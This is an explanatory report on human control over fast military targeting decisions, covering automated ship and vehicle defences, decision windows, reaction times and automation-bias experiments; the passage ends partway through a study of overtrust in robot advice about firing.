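# Human control of fast weapon decisions, and when a machine's suggestion counts as the decision

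## What happens between detecting a target and firing, and where can a person step in?

Some ship guns and air-defence batteries can find an incoming missile and shoot at it without anyone touching the controls, because there are only seconds to respond. Other military software draws up or ranks targets for an officer to approve or reject. Since 2014 states have debated how much human control such weapons need, in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Much of that debate is about how much an officer's approval means. The log entry may be the same whether the officer weighed the evidence or clicked because a target appeared on the screen.

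On the evening of 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea. The American destroyer USS Gravely shot it down, without injuries or damage, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the region. CENTCOM did not name the weapon, but a senior defence official later identified it in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) as the ship's Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that serves as the last layer of defence against missiles. In Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, for CNN, former Navy captain Carl Schuster estimated that the missile was flying at about 600 miles an hour and was some four seconds from the hull when a burst of two or three seconds destroyed it.

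That is one analyst's estimate, but its figures are consistent with each other. A missile flying at 600 miles an hour covers a mile in six seconds, so a gun that opened fire at one mile and needed two seconds would finish four seconds before the missile arrived. *MK 15* (2021), the US Navy's fact file on the gun, gives a firing rate of 4,500 rounds a minute, so a burst of two to three seconds uses 150 to 225 rounds.

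### The engagement sequence

According to the US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, the Phalanx gun combines functions that separate systems usually perform, from search and threat evaluation to kill assessment and cease-fire. Manuals divide the engagement sequence differently, but six steps cover it.

The radar first detects an echo that stands out from sea and sky. The computer then tracks it by joining successive echoes into one moving object with a course and a speed. Next, the system identifies the object, which a machine of this kind does by comparing what its sensors detect with a target profile, a stored set of characteristics. A match shows only that the object behaves like a missile, and a friendly aircraft on the wrong course at the wrong speed could fit the same profile. If several tracks match, the system selects which one to shoot at. It then engages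 the target by aiming and firing, and finally assesses whether the target is still coming and whether to stop.

The US Navy states that Phalanx can do all of this on its own. A person can still step in at several points. The crew decides beforehand whether to switch the gun on and in which mode. During the engagement, someone may check the identification, order or withhold the burst, or stop it once it has begun. The Gravely case shows how little time there can be for the last step, but Lendon did not report whether a sailor ordered the burst or the gun opened fire by itself.

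If the gun did fire by itself, people had still made the decisions behind the burst, but earlier and in general terms. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes autonomous weapons this way. People choose types of target in advance, and the weapon selects particular objects of those types during the attack. The sailor who enables the gun decides that it may shoot at things that fly like missiles, and nobody has to decide whether to shoot at a particular missile.

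Blanchard and Bruun condense published military doctrine into a four-phase targeting cycle: commanders set goals, staffs identify targets and choose the means of attack, forces carry out the mission, and someone assesses the result. The six steps on the Gravely all fall within the third phase. A planned air strike may take much longer to go through the whole cycle, and the decision to use force can develop well before anyone aims a weapon.

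### Software that advises and weapons that act

Much of the newer military software works only in those earlier phases, before anyone fires. A decision-support system is software that gives descriptions, predictions or recommendations to a person who decides, and it applies no force itself. A descriptive output filters or flags information, for instance by marking vehicles in a satellite image. A predictive output forecasts events, such as where enemy troops will move. A recommendation proposes a course of action or nominates a target. One system may do any or all of these, and it need not contain artificial intelligence in the current sense, since programmers built earlier decision aids from hand-written logical rules.

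Recommendation matters most here because it produces a suggestion, a machine output that proposes a target or an action to a person. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) describes a 2023 panel at which Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, argued that people can catch errors when a system only identifies objects, but are much less able to when it selects actions. His point is sound, but description can steer a decision too. Software that sorts intelligence by priority determines which people and buildings an analyst looks at, and the analyst cannot easily correct for what never appeared on the screen.

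The usual working definition of an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, although governments dispute the exact wording. It need not contain artificial intelligence, and some writers count landmines. Blanchard and Bruun argue that autonomous weapons differ in practice from decision-support systems in how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents it. A decision-support system that makes the same mistake displays a false statement, and harm follows only if a person believes the statement and acts on it. So the safety measures for an autonomous weapon are limits on target types, area and duration, along with some means of shutting it down, while the safety of a decision-support system depends on whether its user can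 question, correct or disregard its output.

The line between decision support and decision-making blurs once somebody connects the advice to a launcher. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages a target that the system has detected and selected, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the category can depend as much on how a force configures and commands a system as on the hardware. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law who spoke on the same panel as Pavlin, defined a decision-making system as one whose software can connect to the physical means of carrying out the decision, whether or not a human has a role. A Patriot in manual mode therefore works like decision support on Blanchard and Bruun's view but is still a decision-making system on Klonowska's. Their view reflects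 how the system is being used at the time, while hers has the advantage of accounting for how a change of mode alone can remove the operator's approval.

### The ladder of human involvement

Engineers had terms for these arrangements long before the weapons debate. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and set out ten levels of automation, from a human doing everything to a machine doing the entire task alone. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted this line of research to attacks and reduced the scale to five levels. Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of autonomous weapons, meant the levels as a standard for judging weapons as well as a description of them.

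At his first level, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, a program lists targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program selects one target, and a person must approve it before anything fires. At the fourth, the program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack. At the fifth, the program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement.

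Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, kept most of this but rewrote the fourth level so that the program selects and engages targets while a person supervises and can override its choices and abort the attack. This changes when the person acts. With a veto, the system waits for the person before firing, whereas a supervisor may see the engagement only once it has begun, perhaps in time to save the second target but not the first.

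| Arrangement | What the machine does | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation (Sharkey's level 1) | Does not select the target | Examines the target and starts the attack | No shot |
| Choice (level 2) | Lists possible targets | Picks one, or none | No shot |
| Approval (level 3) | Proposes one target | Says yes or no | No shot |
| Veto (level 4) | Selects a target and waits for a limited time | Says no in time, or lets it proceed | The machine fires |
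| Supervision (level 4 as Amoroso and Tamburrini have it) | Selects and engages | Watches, and may override or abort | The machine fires and carries on |
| Absence (level 5) | Selects and engages | Set the mission earlier | The machine fires |

Sharkey accepts the first level, accepts the second if the person has the time and attention to deliberate, and rejects the rest. He objects to approval because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who belong to the same committee, also want the first two levels to be the normal rule, but they would allow supervision for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles against incoming fire, and they name Phalanx as an example. Their exception seems hard to avoid, because the gun would be useless if a ship's crew had to deliberate over each missile in its last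 six seconds of flight. Sharkey's reasons for rejecting the lower levels apply more strongly to an attack in a town than to a burst of fire over open water.

A single ladder puts the whole engagement at one level, but a crew may leave detection and tracking entirely to the machine and keep the firing decision for itself. Sheridan and two colleagues later separated four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) so that each could have its own degree of automation. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected. The ladder is still useful for the step just before firing.

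### What silence does

The dividing line in the table's last column is between approval and veto. The two can look nearly alike on a console, with one proposed target and one person who may answer. But if the operator doesn't answer because they are busy with another track, have lost the data link or haven't decided, the weapon can fire under veto but not under approval.

Suppose a system makes 100 suggestions, 10 of them wrong, and the operator answers 60 in time, all correctly. If errors are equally common among the 40 unanswered suggestions, 4 of those are wrong and 36 are real threats. Under approval, none of the 40 leads to a shot, so no wrong target comes under fire but 36 real threats get through. Under veto, all 40 lead to shots, so no real threat gets through but 4 wrong targets come under fire. More generally, if *w* is the share of suggestions that are wrong and *a* is the share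 answered in time, (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*) of all suggestions are real threats that get through under approval, and *w*(1 − *a*) lead to shots at wrong targets under veto.

If the operator has no time to respond, a system that needs approval never fires, while one that fires unless vetoed attacks every target it selects, just as it would with no operator. A navy defending a ship against missiles will more readily accept the veto system, because failing to fire may mean losing the ship. For an attack on people in a populated place, approval ought to be preferred. Sharkey argues that letting an attack go ahead unless someone intervenes undermines presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians, including the rule that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

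But the example optimistically assumes that the operator checks the suggestions. If the same operator approved every one without looking, all 10 wrong targets would be fired on in either arrangement, because someone who always agrees never vetoes. Approval protects people from the machine's errors only to the extent that the operator rejects suggestions for good reason.

Good reason has a legal content. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, comprises the rules on conduct in armed conflict, and three of them bear on every attack:

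- Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians (unless and for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting) or civilian objects.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage, which must itself be concrete and direct.
- Precaution requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

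No single step in the engagement sequence is enough to satisfy these rules. At the panel that Woodcock recorded, Neil Davison, an adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gave the example of a system that detects the shape of a tank. The system does not judge whether attacking that tank at that moment would be lawful, which depends on such things as who is nearby. A match with a target profile is a technical substitute for part of the legal judgement, and someone has to make the rest of it.

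The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* lists three requirements for anyone supervising an autonomous system: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so. A stop button provides only the mechanism. The time available is the decision window, which runs from the moment a person can see the suggestion to the last moment their answer can change the outcome. On the Gravely, the missile determined how long that window was. Such pressure is inherent because it comes from the threat itself, and an organisation can't order more time. An analyst working through a list of proposed targets is often under induced pressure, which comes from the pace the organisation has chosen and can change. Klonowska observed that it matters a great deal whether the user of a decision-support system has one hour, three or five.

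Any weapon or targeting system that involves a person at any point in the sequence raises two questions. Can that person judge the machine's suggestion in the time available to decide, and if they approve it, does the law treat their approval as the decision?

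## How much time do these weapons leave, and how much does a person need?

A person who must approve a shot gets only part of the time that the threat spends in the air. The radar uses some of it to build a track and classify the object, and the interceptor uses some to reach the meeting point. Suppose a missile flying at speed *v* first appears at distance *D*, and the defenders want to hit it at distance *d* with an interceptor flying at speed *u*. If tracking and classification take time *t*, the decision window *W* is

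*W* = (*D* − *d*)/*v* − *t* − *d*/*u*

If *W* is negative, even instant approval would come too late. The formula assumes steady speeds and a head-on approach, so its results are rough, but good enough to separate fractions of a second from seconds and minutes.

### Grenades fired at tanks

Active protection systems leave the least time. They are sets of small sensors and launchers on an armoured vehicle that intercept anti-tank weapons just before impact. A grenade fired from 100 metres away and flying at 300 metres a second arrives in 0.33 seconds.

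The machine itself may need most of that time. The Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts*, a 2016 briefing for the US Congress, cites Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a grenade from an RPG-7, a common shoulder-fired launcher, only if the shooter is at least 30 to 100 metres away. For a typical anti-tank missile, the minimum is 400 metres. A system that reacts in 0.5 milliseconds could stop either from within 10 metres. The Budget Office calls the second system nearly 100 times faster, but 300 divided by 0.5 is 600, so at least one of its figures is inexact.

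The range for the grenade makes sense. In 300 milliseconds, an object travels 30 metres at 100 metres per second and 90 metres at 300 metres per second, and an RPG-7 grenade leaves the tube slowly before its rocket motor speeds it up. The figure for the missile is harder to explain, since a missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 1.3 seconds to cover 400 metres. The estimate must be based on a much faster missile or include more than reaction time.

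Few public figures exist for Trophy, the Israeli system. A 2017 blog post, Below the Turret Ring's *Hardkill APS overview*, attributes an estimate of 300 to 350 milliseconds to German Army experts and puts the interception 10 to 30 metres from the vehicle. This is weak evidence, but the estimate is in the same range as the Budget Office's slower example.

*Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found 17 models of active protection systems that destroy incoming projectiles. All 17 are designed to detect and intercept a projectile without human authorisation, because there is far too little time to obtain it. The crew can override the system or switch it off, but not in response to a particular grenade.

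Some shots at a tank take longer to arrive. Some anti-tank missiles have a range of four kilometres, and at 300 metres a second they would take about 13 seconds to cover it. If the vehicle's sensors detected the missile at launch, a crew member might have time to respond. But designers have to plan for the closest shot, and a system that must act alone against a grenade fired from 100 metres will usually act alone against the distant missile too.

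### A missile coming over the horizon

Ships usually have more time. A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it crosses the radar horizon. The distance to the horizon is about 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres. The constant accounts for the bending of radar waves in the atmosphere. With an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5, the horizon is about 27.6 kilometres away, and a missile flying at 300 metres a second takes about 92 seconds to cover that distance.

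The person has much less than 92 seconds to decide. Suppose tracking and classification take 10 seconds, and the crew wants to hit the missile 10 kilometres from the ship with an interceptor that averages 900 metres a second. The missile reaches that point after 59 seconds, and the interceptor needs 11 seconds to get there, so it has to launch by 48 seconds. Tracking and classification take up the first 10 of those, which leaves the person about 38 seconds.

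Against a missile flying at 900 metres a second, the same plan has a window of minus 1.5 seconds, so nobody could approve the shot in time. Intercepting at five kilometres instead would give the captain nearly 10 seconds but leave little room for a second attempt. These cases are favourable because they assume the radar detects the missile as soon as it clears the horizon. If waves hide the slower missile until it is 14 kilometres away, the window for a hit at five kilometres is about 14 seconds.

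Guns such as Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper fire at whatever gets past the interceptors. A missile two kilometres away, roughly the limit of Phalanx's range, hits the ship in 6.7 seconds at 300 metres a second and in 2.2 seconds at 900. The gun needs part of that time to fire, and it has to destroy the missile far enough away that the fragments do little damage. But a crew that has followed the missile since it appeared on the horizon can decide before it comes within the gun's range. Only a crew taken by surprise has to decide within those few seconds.

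SIPRI found too little public information to compare navies' rules for using these systems, but it assumes that close-in guns normally fire by themselves under human supervision. Aegis, the American combat system that also controls a ship's longer-range missiles, has a fully automatic mode that the navy reserves for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

### Rockets, drones and aircraft

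A rocket that averages 300 metres a second along a 10-kilometre path is in the air for 33 seconds. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against such rockets, predicts where the rocket will land and then assesses whether it is worth intercepting. If the prediction takes 5 seconds, the interceptor flies for 10 seconds, and the interception has to happen 5 seconds before impact, an operator has 13 seconds to decide.

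Drones are often slower, but many may arrive at once. An attack drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 100 seconds to cross five kilometres. If 20 arrive together and one operator has to approve each shot separately, that leaves 5 seconds per drone, less the time the gun takes to fire. The operator could approve firing on all 20 at once and keep most of the 100 seconds to decide, but would then be judging the drones as a group, and the gun could fire on a friendly drone that had strayed among them.

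In longer-range air defence, the time left for a decision varies widely with the threat. SIPRI cites a reported reach of 250 kilometres for the Russian S-400. An aircraft detected at that distance and flying at 250 metres a second takes 10 minutes to come within 100 kilometres. If tracking takes 10 seconds and an interceptor averaging one kilometre a second takes another 100 to reach the aircraft, about eight minutes remain for the decision. On the same assumptions, a ballistic missile approaching at two kilometres a second and intercepted at 30 kilometres leaves 70 seconds. This helps to explain why, according to SIPRI, the choice between human approval and supervised automatic fire on systems such as Patriot depends on the type of threat and how close it is.

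SIPRI also reports that Rapier, a British air-defence missile, takes six seconds from detection to launch. Sales material and press reports often give this kind of figure, which measures how long the system needs rather than how long an operator has. It is little help in judging human control unless one also knows how far away the target was.

### Hypersonic missiles and plans for a missile shield

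American officials have recently cited short response times to argue for more automation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described a hypothetical case in which the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. According to SecurityWeek, he said that a human operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes" what they were firing at. A hypersonic missile flies faster than five times the speed of sound, or about 1.5 kilometres a second at high altitude, so it covers at least 135 kilometres in 90 seconds.

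Ninety seconds is plenty of time to press a button. Michael argues that the operator could not tell what the object was, and that letting the machine fire would carry little risk because the interception would happen in space against something coming at the defenders. The argument depends largely on the second claim, which is reasonable above the atmosphere, where there are no airliners, but does not support automatic fire at lower altitudes.

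Michael was talking about Golden Dome, the planned American shield against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. Its programme manager, General Michael Guetlein, said on 14 September 2026 that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, meaning that a person would approve every engagement, with more automation as the threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), who support the programme, quote him in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* and conclude that a large attack would leave no time for a human decision on each shot. Guetlein's arrangement would protect against a mistaken launch in peacetime, but human approval would start to give way to automation in the kind of attack the United States is building the shield to stop.

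La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports a stronger demand from Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command. He wants an automated network that responds in milliseconds to replace separate systems that depend on human-speed decisions. For one missile 90 seconds away, cutting a calculation from one second to one millisecond saves about one second. Machine speed helps much more when there are many missiles. If 100 arrive within the same 90 seconds and one person has to approve the shots one after another, that person has 0.9 seconds for each. Gopalaswamy and Dant describe this problem as deciding which interceptor takes which missile, and which objects are only decoys or debris.

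Nuclear missiles have the longest flights. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, according to Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*. A leader has only the time left after sensors detect the launch and officers assess it, and carrying out an order to retaliate also takes time.

| System and threat | Time | What the figure measures | Below one second? |
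|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle protection, grenade from 100 m at 300 m/s | 0.33 s | Whole flight | Yes |
| Vehicle protection, missile from 4 km at 300 m/s | 13 s | Whole flight | No, unless the sensors detect it late |
| Close-in naval gun, missile 2 km away at 900 m/s | 2.2 s | Remaining flight | No, but the gun needs most of it |
| Close-in naval gun, missile 2 km away at 300 m/s | 6.7 s | Remaining flight | No |
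| Ship's interceptor, missile from the horizon at 300 m/s | 38 s | Decision window, calculated | No |
| Rocket defence, 10 km path | 13 s | Decision window, calculated | No |
| Defence against 20 drones, one operator | 5 s per drone | Share of the flight time | No |
| Long-range air defence, aircraft | 8 min | Decision window, calculated | No |
| Long-range air defence, ballistic missile | 70 s | Decision window, calculated | No |
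| Missile shield, one hypersonic missile | 90 s | Michael's hypothetical | No |
| Nuclear early warning | Under 30 min | Launch to impact, per Amoroso and colleagues | No |

The first row is the only one where the threat's flight time alone leaves less than one second. A large missile attack could also leave less than one second, but because of the number of targets.

### Reacting and stopping

Psychologists have been measuring reaction times since the nineteenth century. In the simplest experiment, the participant holds a finger over a key and presses it when a lamp comes on. Healthy young adults take about 0.2 to 0.25 seconds. This is close to the best a person can achieve, because they know that the lamp is coming and what to do. A sailor several hours into an uneventful watch will probably be slower.

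Choosing takes longer. In 1952 the British psychologist William Edmund Hick published experiments with up to ten lamps, each with its own key, and found that reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of options. For *n* equally likely options, a common form of Hick's law is

*RT* = *a* + *b* log₂ *n*

where *a* is the simple reaction time and *b* is the time that each doubling of the options adds. With typical values of 0.2 seconds for *a* and 0.15 for *b*, a choice between two keys takes 0.35 seconds, between four 0.5, and between eight 0.65. Long practice and natural pairings of signal and key can make *b* much smaller.

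By these figures, a perfectly alert gunner needs 0.35 seconds to choose between firing and holding fire. A grenade at 300 metres a second travels 105 metres in that time, so one fired from 100 metres would already have hit. A vehicle's protection system that had to wait for the gunner would be useless against many of the attacks an army buys it to stop.

Cancelling an action also takes time. In a stop-signal experiment, participants respond to a signal as fast as they can, but on some trials a second signal means they should not respond. Gordon Logan and William Cowan proposed in 1984 that the processes of responding and stopping race each other, and that the person stops only if the stopping process finishes first. A successful stop produces no movement to time, so researchers have to estimate how long stopping takes. They adjust the delay between the two signals until the participant stops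 on half the trials that include the second signal, then subtract that delay from the average reaction time. If someone normally responds in 450 milliseconds and stops half the time when the delay is 230 milliseconds, their stopping time is about 220 milliseconds. Healthy adults typically need 200 to 250 milliseconds.

This applies to an operator who is about to approve a shot and sees a warning at the last moment. If the warning comes less than about a fifth of a second before the press, the finger will probably go down anyway. But someone supervising an automatic gun has to make a new movement to stop it, so the ordinary reaction times apply. At 4,500 rounds a minute, Phalanx fires about 26 rounds in the 0.35 seconds that a two-way choice takes, even if the gun stops the instant the supervisor presses the button.

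### Recognising a civilian aircraft

Participants in these experiments do not have to work out what the lamp is. An operator who has to decide whether a track is an attacking jet or an airliner needs evidence, and much of the delay comes from waiting for it. Radar has to measure an aircraft's height more than once to show whether it is climbing. If the antenna turns once every four seconds, three measurements take at least eight seconds. A radio warning may take 10 seconds to speak, and the pilot, if listening on that frequency, may take another 10 to answer. In those 20 seconds an airliner flying at 250 metres a second covers five kilometres.

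Phalanx is fast partly because it doesn't answer this question. SIPRI lists the three tests its computer applies to a track: whether the object is getting closer, whether its path will hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects within a set range of speeds, which the crew can adjust. Many larger air-defence systems also send out an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but this can positively identify only friends. The equipment can't distinguish an airliner that doesn't answer from an enemy, and close-in guns usually don't have it.

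Armed forces make up for this by doing some of the recognition beforehand. During operations they give the system the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft and mark zones where it is safe to fire. Location also helps. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that forces have so far used systems like Phalanx mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. So a sailor who cannot identify an object in six seconds may still have good grounds for leaving the gun on, though those grounds weaken once an unexpected airliner could enter the zone.

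Minutes make recognition possible, but they don't guarantee the right answer, because someone still has to use them to look at the evidence. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that their own system had correctly reported as climbing.

### Pressure from the threat and pressure from the organisation

Amoroso and colleagues use early warning of nuclear attack as their example of inherent time pressure. For three reasons, they doubt that faster software for interpreting sensor data would give leaders more time to think. Good average results in tests cannot show that a particular alarm is real. Systems that learn from data also make strange errors that a person looking at the same scene would avoid. And because their workings are hard to inspect, finding out why the system raised the alarm takes more time.

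To see how much the first reason matters, suppose a system checks for launches once a minute and raises a false alarm only once in a million checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the system would raise a false alarm about every two years. If a real attack came once a century, there would be roughly 50 false alarms for each real one, so a leader could not safely act on the alarm alone.

Amoroso and colleagues claim that checking the software's output may use up the time gained and may even leave leaders with less time than before. The first is plausible, but the second happens only if the additional checking takes longer than the software saved. Suppose that officers need six minutes to assess a warning by hand and the software needs one, which saves five minutes. If the officers then spend four minutes checking its output, they are one minute ahead, and if they spend six, they are one minute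 behind. But they would have to confirm a warning from older equipment too, so only the checking beyond that counts against the software. This additional work may be small where a ground radar can independently confirm a satellite's report. Their argument is more convincing when the software combines all the sources into one conclusion and leaves nothing separate to compare it with.

Even inherent pressure depends partly on choices that have to be made before an attack begins. The 30-minute limit constrains a government that intends to retaliate before the warheads land, but much less one whose forces can survive the attack and answer later. At sea, raising the antenna in the earlier example from 20 to 30 metres adds 14 seconds of warning. A radar aircraft at 3,000 metres could in principle see the same missile from about 235 kilometres, 13 minutes before impact.

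Amoroso and colleagues illustrate induced pressure with reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza by the magazines +972 and Local Call, which rely on anonymous sources. Sources in the Israeli military's targeting division said automation had raised target production from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source described pressure to keep up and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. A source who worked with Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants, reported spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male.

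Twenty seconds is far longer than any laboratory reaction time. It is about enough to read a name and look at a picture, but hardly enough to open the intelligence behind a suggestion and question it. No incoming missile forced reviewers to decide that quickly. At 100 suggestions a day, one reviewer working eight hours would have 4.8 minutes for each, and ten reviewers would have 48. Commanders can add reviewers, or they can leave some suggestions unreviewed and not act on them. Amoroso and colleagues warn that competition makes both choices harder, because an army that fears its opponent is deciding faster will be reluctant to slow down.

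## Do people under time pressure judge a machine's suggestion or follow it?

An operator with seven or twenty seconds has time to press either button. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how often people in that position go along with a machine that is wrong, mostly under the name "automation bias". In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use the term for any over-reliance on an automated system, whether or not the person had evidence that the system was wrong.

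Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong suggestion, for instance by approving a strike on an ambulance that the software labelled an army truck. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, as when a sailor overlooks a missile on the radar because no alarm sounded. Requiring a person to approve the machine's suggestions does not prevent errors of omission, because in those cases there is no suggestion to reject.

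Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick observed both errors in an experiment published in 1999. Volunteers carried out a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and gave advice. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and volunteers who had it did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that it failed to announce, and they followed its wrong advice even when fully accurate instruments contradicted it.

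### When following the machine makes sense

People who agree with a machine more often under time pressure are not necessarily biased. Suppose a person identifies aircraft correctly with probability *p* and a machine with probability *m*, their errors are independent, and friends and enemies are equally common. If the two disagree, the probability that the machine is right is

*m*(1 − *p*) / [*m*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *m*)]

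If a machine is right 80% of the time, a person who is right 90% of the time should overrule it when they disagree, because the machine is right in only 31% of their disagreements. If time pressure cuts the person's accuracy to 60%, the machine is right in 73% of them. The person then does better by following the machine, but their approval adds very little to what it would have done alone.

An experiment can demonstrate automation bias only if it includes cases in which the machine is wrong and the person could have known. A high rate of agreement alone is not enough. The experiments described here gave people seconds or longer, so they do not apply to a grenade fired at a tank from 100 metres, where nobody has time to respond.

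### Information displays and recommendations

Some of the oldest experiments compared software that gives information with software that recommends an action. In 1990 Crocoll and Coury had volunteers identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them, with an aid that reported the aircraft's likely identity, recommended an action, or did both. All three versions helped when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, performance suffered least among the volunteers who had seen only the identity.

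Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, found much the same with trained people. They had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that told them what to do. Accurate information from either display improved the pilots' handling of the ice. When the information was inaccurate, they did worse than the pilots with no aid, especially with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. They concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

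In a 2007 military version, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had 18 participants make engagement decisions in a simulated command post. The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time. At 80%, its errors harmed decisions more when it recommended a decision than when it only organised the information. At 60%, its errors harmed decisions in both cases. The groups in all three experiments were small, but the results agree. A plausible explanation is that an operator who reads "climbing, no answer to radio calls" still has to decide what that means, while one who reads "engage" has to go back to the evidence in order to disagree, and may not have time.

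Current military software includes both systems that inform and systems that suggest courses of action. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) puts TITAN, an American ground station that combines and displays battlefield data, in the first group. His second group includes Thunderforge, an American planning project built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It also includes Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known targeting software, though his list of contracts marks Maven's use of language models as an inference. Drinkall's experiments tested the models and involved no officers, so they don't show how a staff would respond to such advice. The older results suggest that commanders have more reason to worry about Thunderforge's errors than about TITAN's, if both are wrong equally often.

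### Seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft

The largest experiment on following military advice is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an online survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing and tail shape, and practised five times without a time limit. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which some of the features were partly or wholly hidden. After most of these judgements, an adviser offered an identification, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI system or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing and training or was still in testing, and whether its identification was right.

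Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with no background in AI, 25% among those in the middle of the scale, and 16% among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to overconfidence, arguing that people who know a little about AI believe they understand it but don't yet know its limits.

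Two details weaken the survey as evidence of automation bias. Participants also deferred to people, and when advisers had extensive training, the human analyst changed more minds than the AI did. Participants were also poor at the task, getting an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, when guessing would give 2.5. People who are close to guessing have little evidence of their own to weigh against a suggestion, so accepting it may be reasonable.

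The survey also can't isolate the effect of time. In the harder rounds, the rate of switching rose by 3.5 percentage points with an AI adviser and by 4.1 with a human one. But those rounds combined tighter conditions with better-hidden features, and they always came after the easier ones, when participants may have been tired. The time limit applied to the first identification, before the advice appeared, so it affected how much people saw of the aircraft more than how long they had to judge the suggestion.

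Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. Their statistical model predicts that when the AI was wrong, cadets would switch to its answer 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. Cadets also changed their answer almost twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still being tested, while civilians treated the two nearly alike.

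This is encouraging for armies, but it is less clear why the cadets did better. They got 77% of the practice pictures right and the civilians 52%, and wrong advice can only overturn a right answer if the person had one to begin with. If those accuracies had carried over to the timed rounds, wrong advice would have overturned about 11% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the civilians'. That makes the gap wider, but it also suggests that cadets resisted bad advice partly because they could do the task. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference, which they think may come from military education. They did not test that explanation, and the civilians answered in 2022, before chatbots made AI errors familiar to many people. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

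### Advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people followed machines much more readily. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds apiece, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. Before choosing, they had been reminded that a mistake could kill children.

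When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3% in the second (423 participants), even though the robot had told them it could be wrong. In the first experiment, their accuracy fell from 72.1% before the advice to 53.8% after the robot contradicted them. In the second, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

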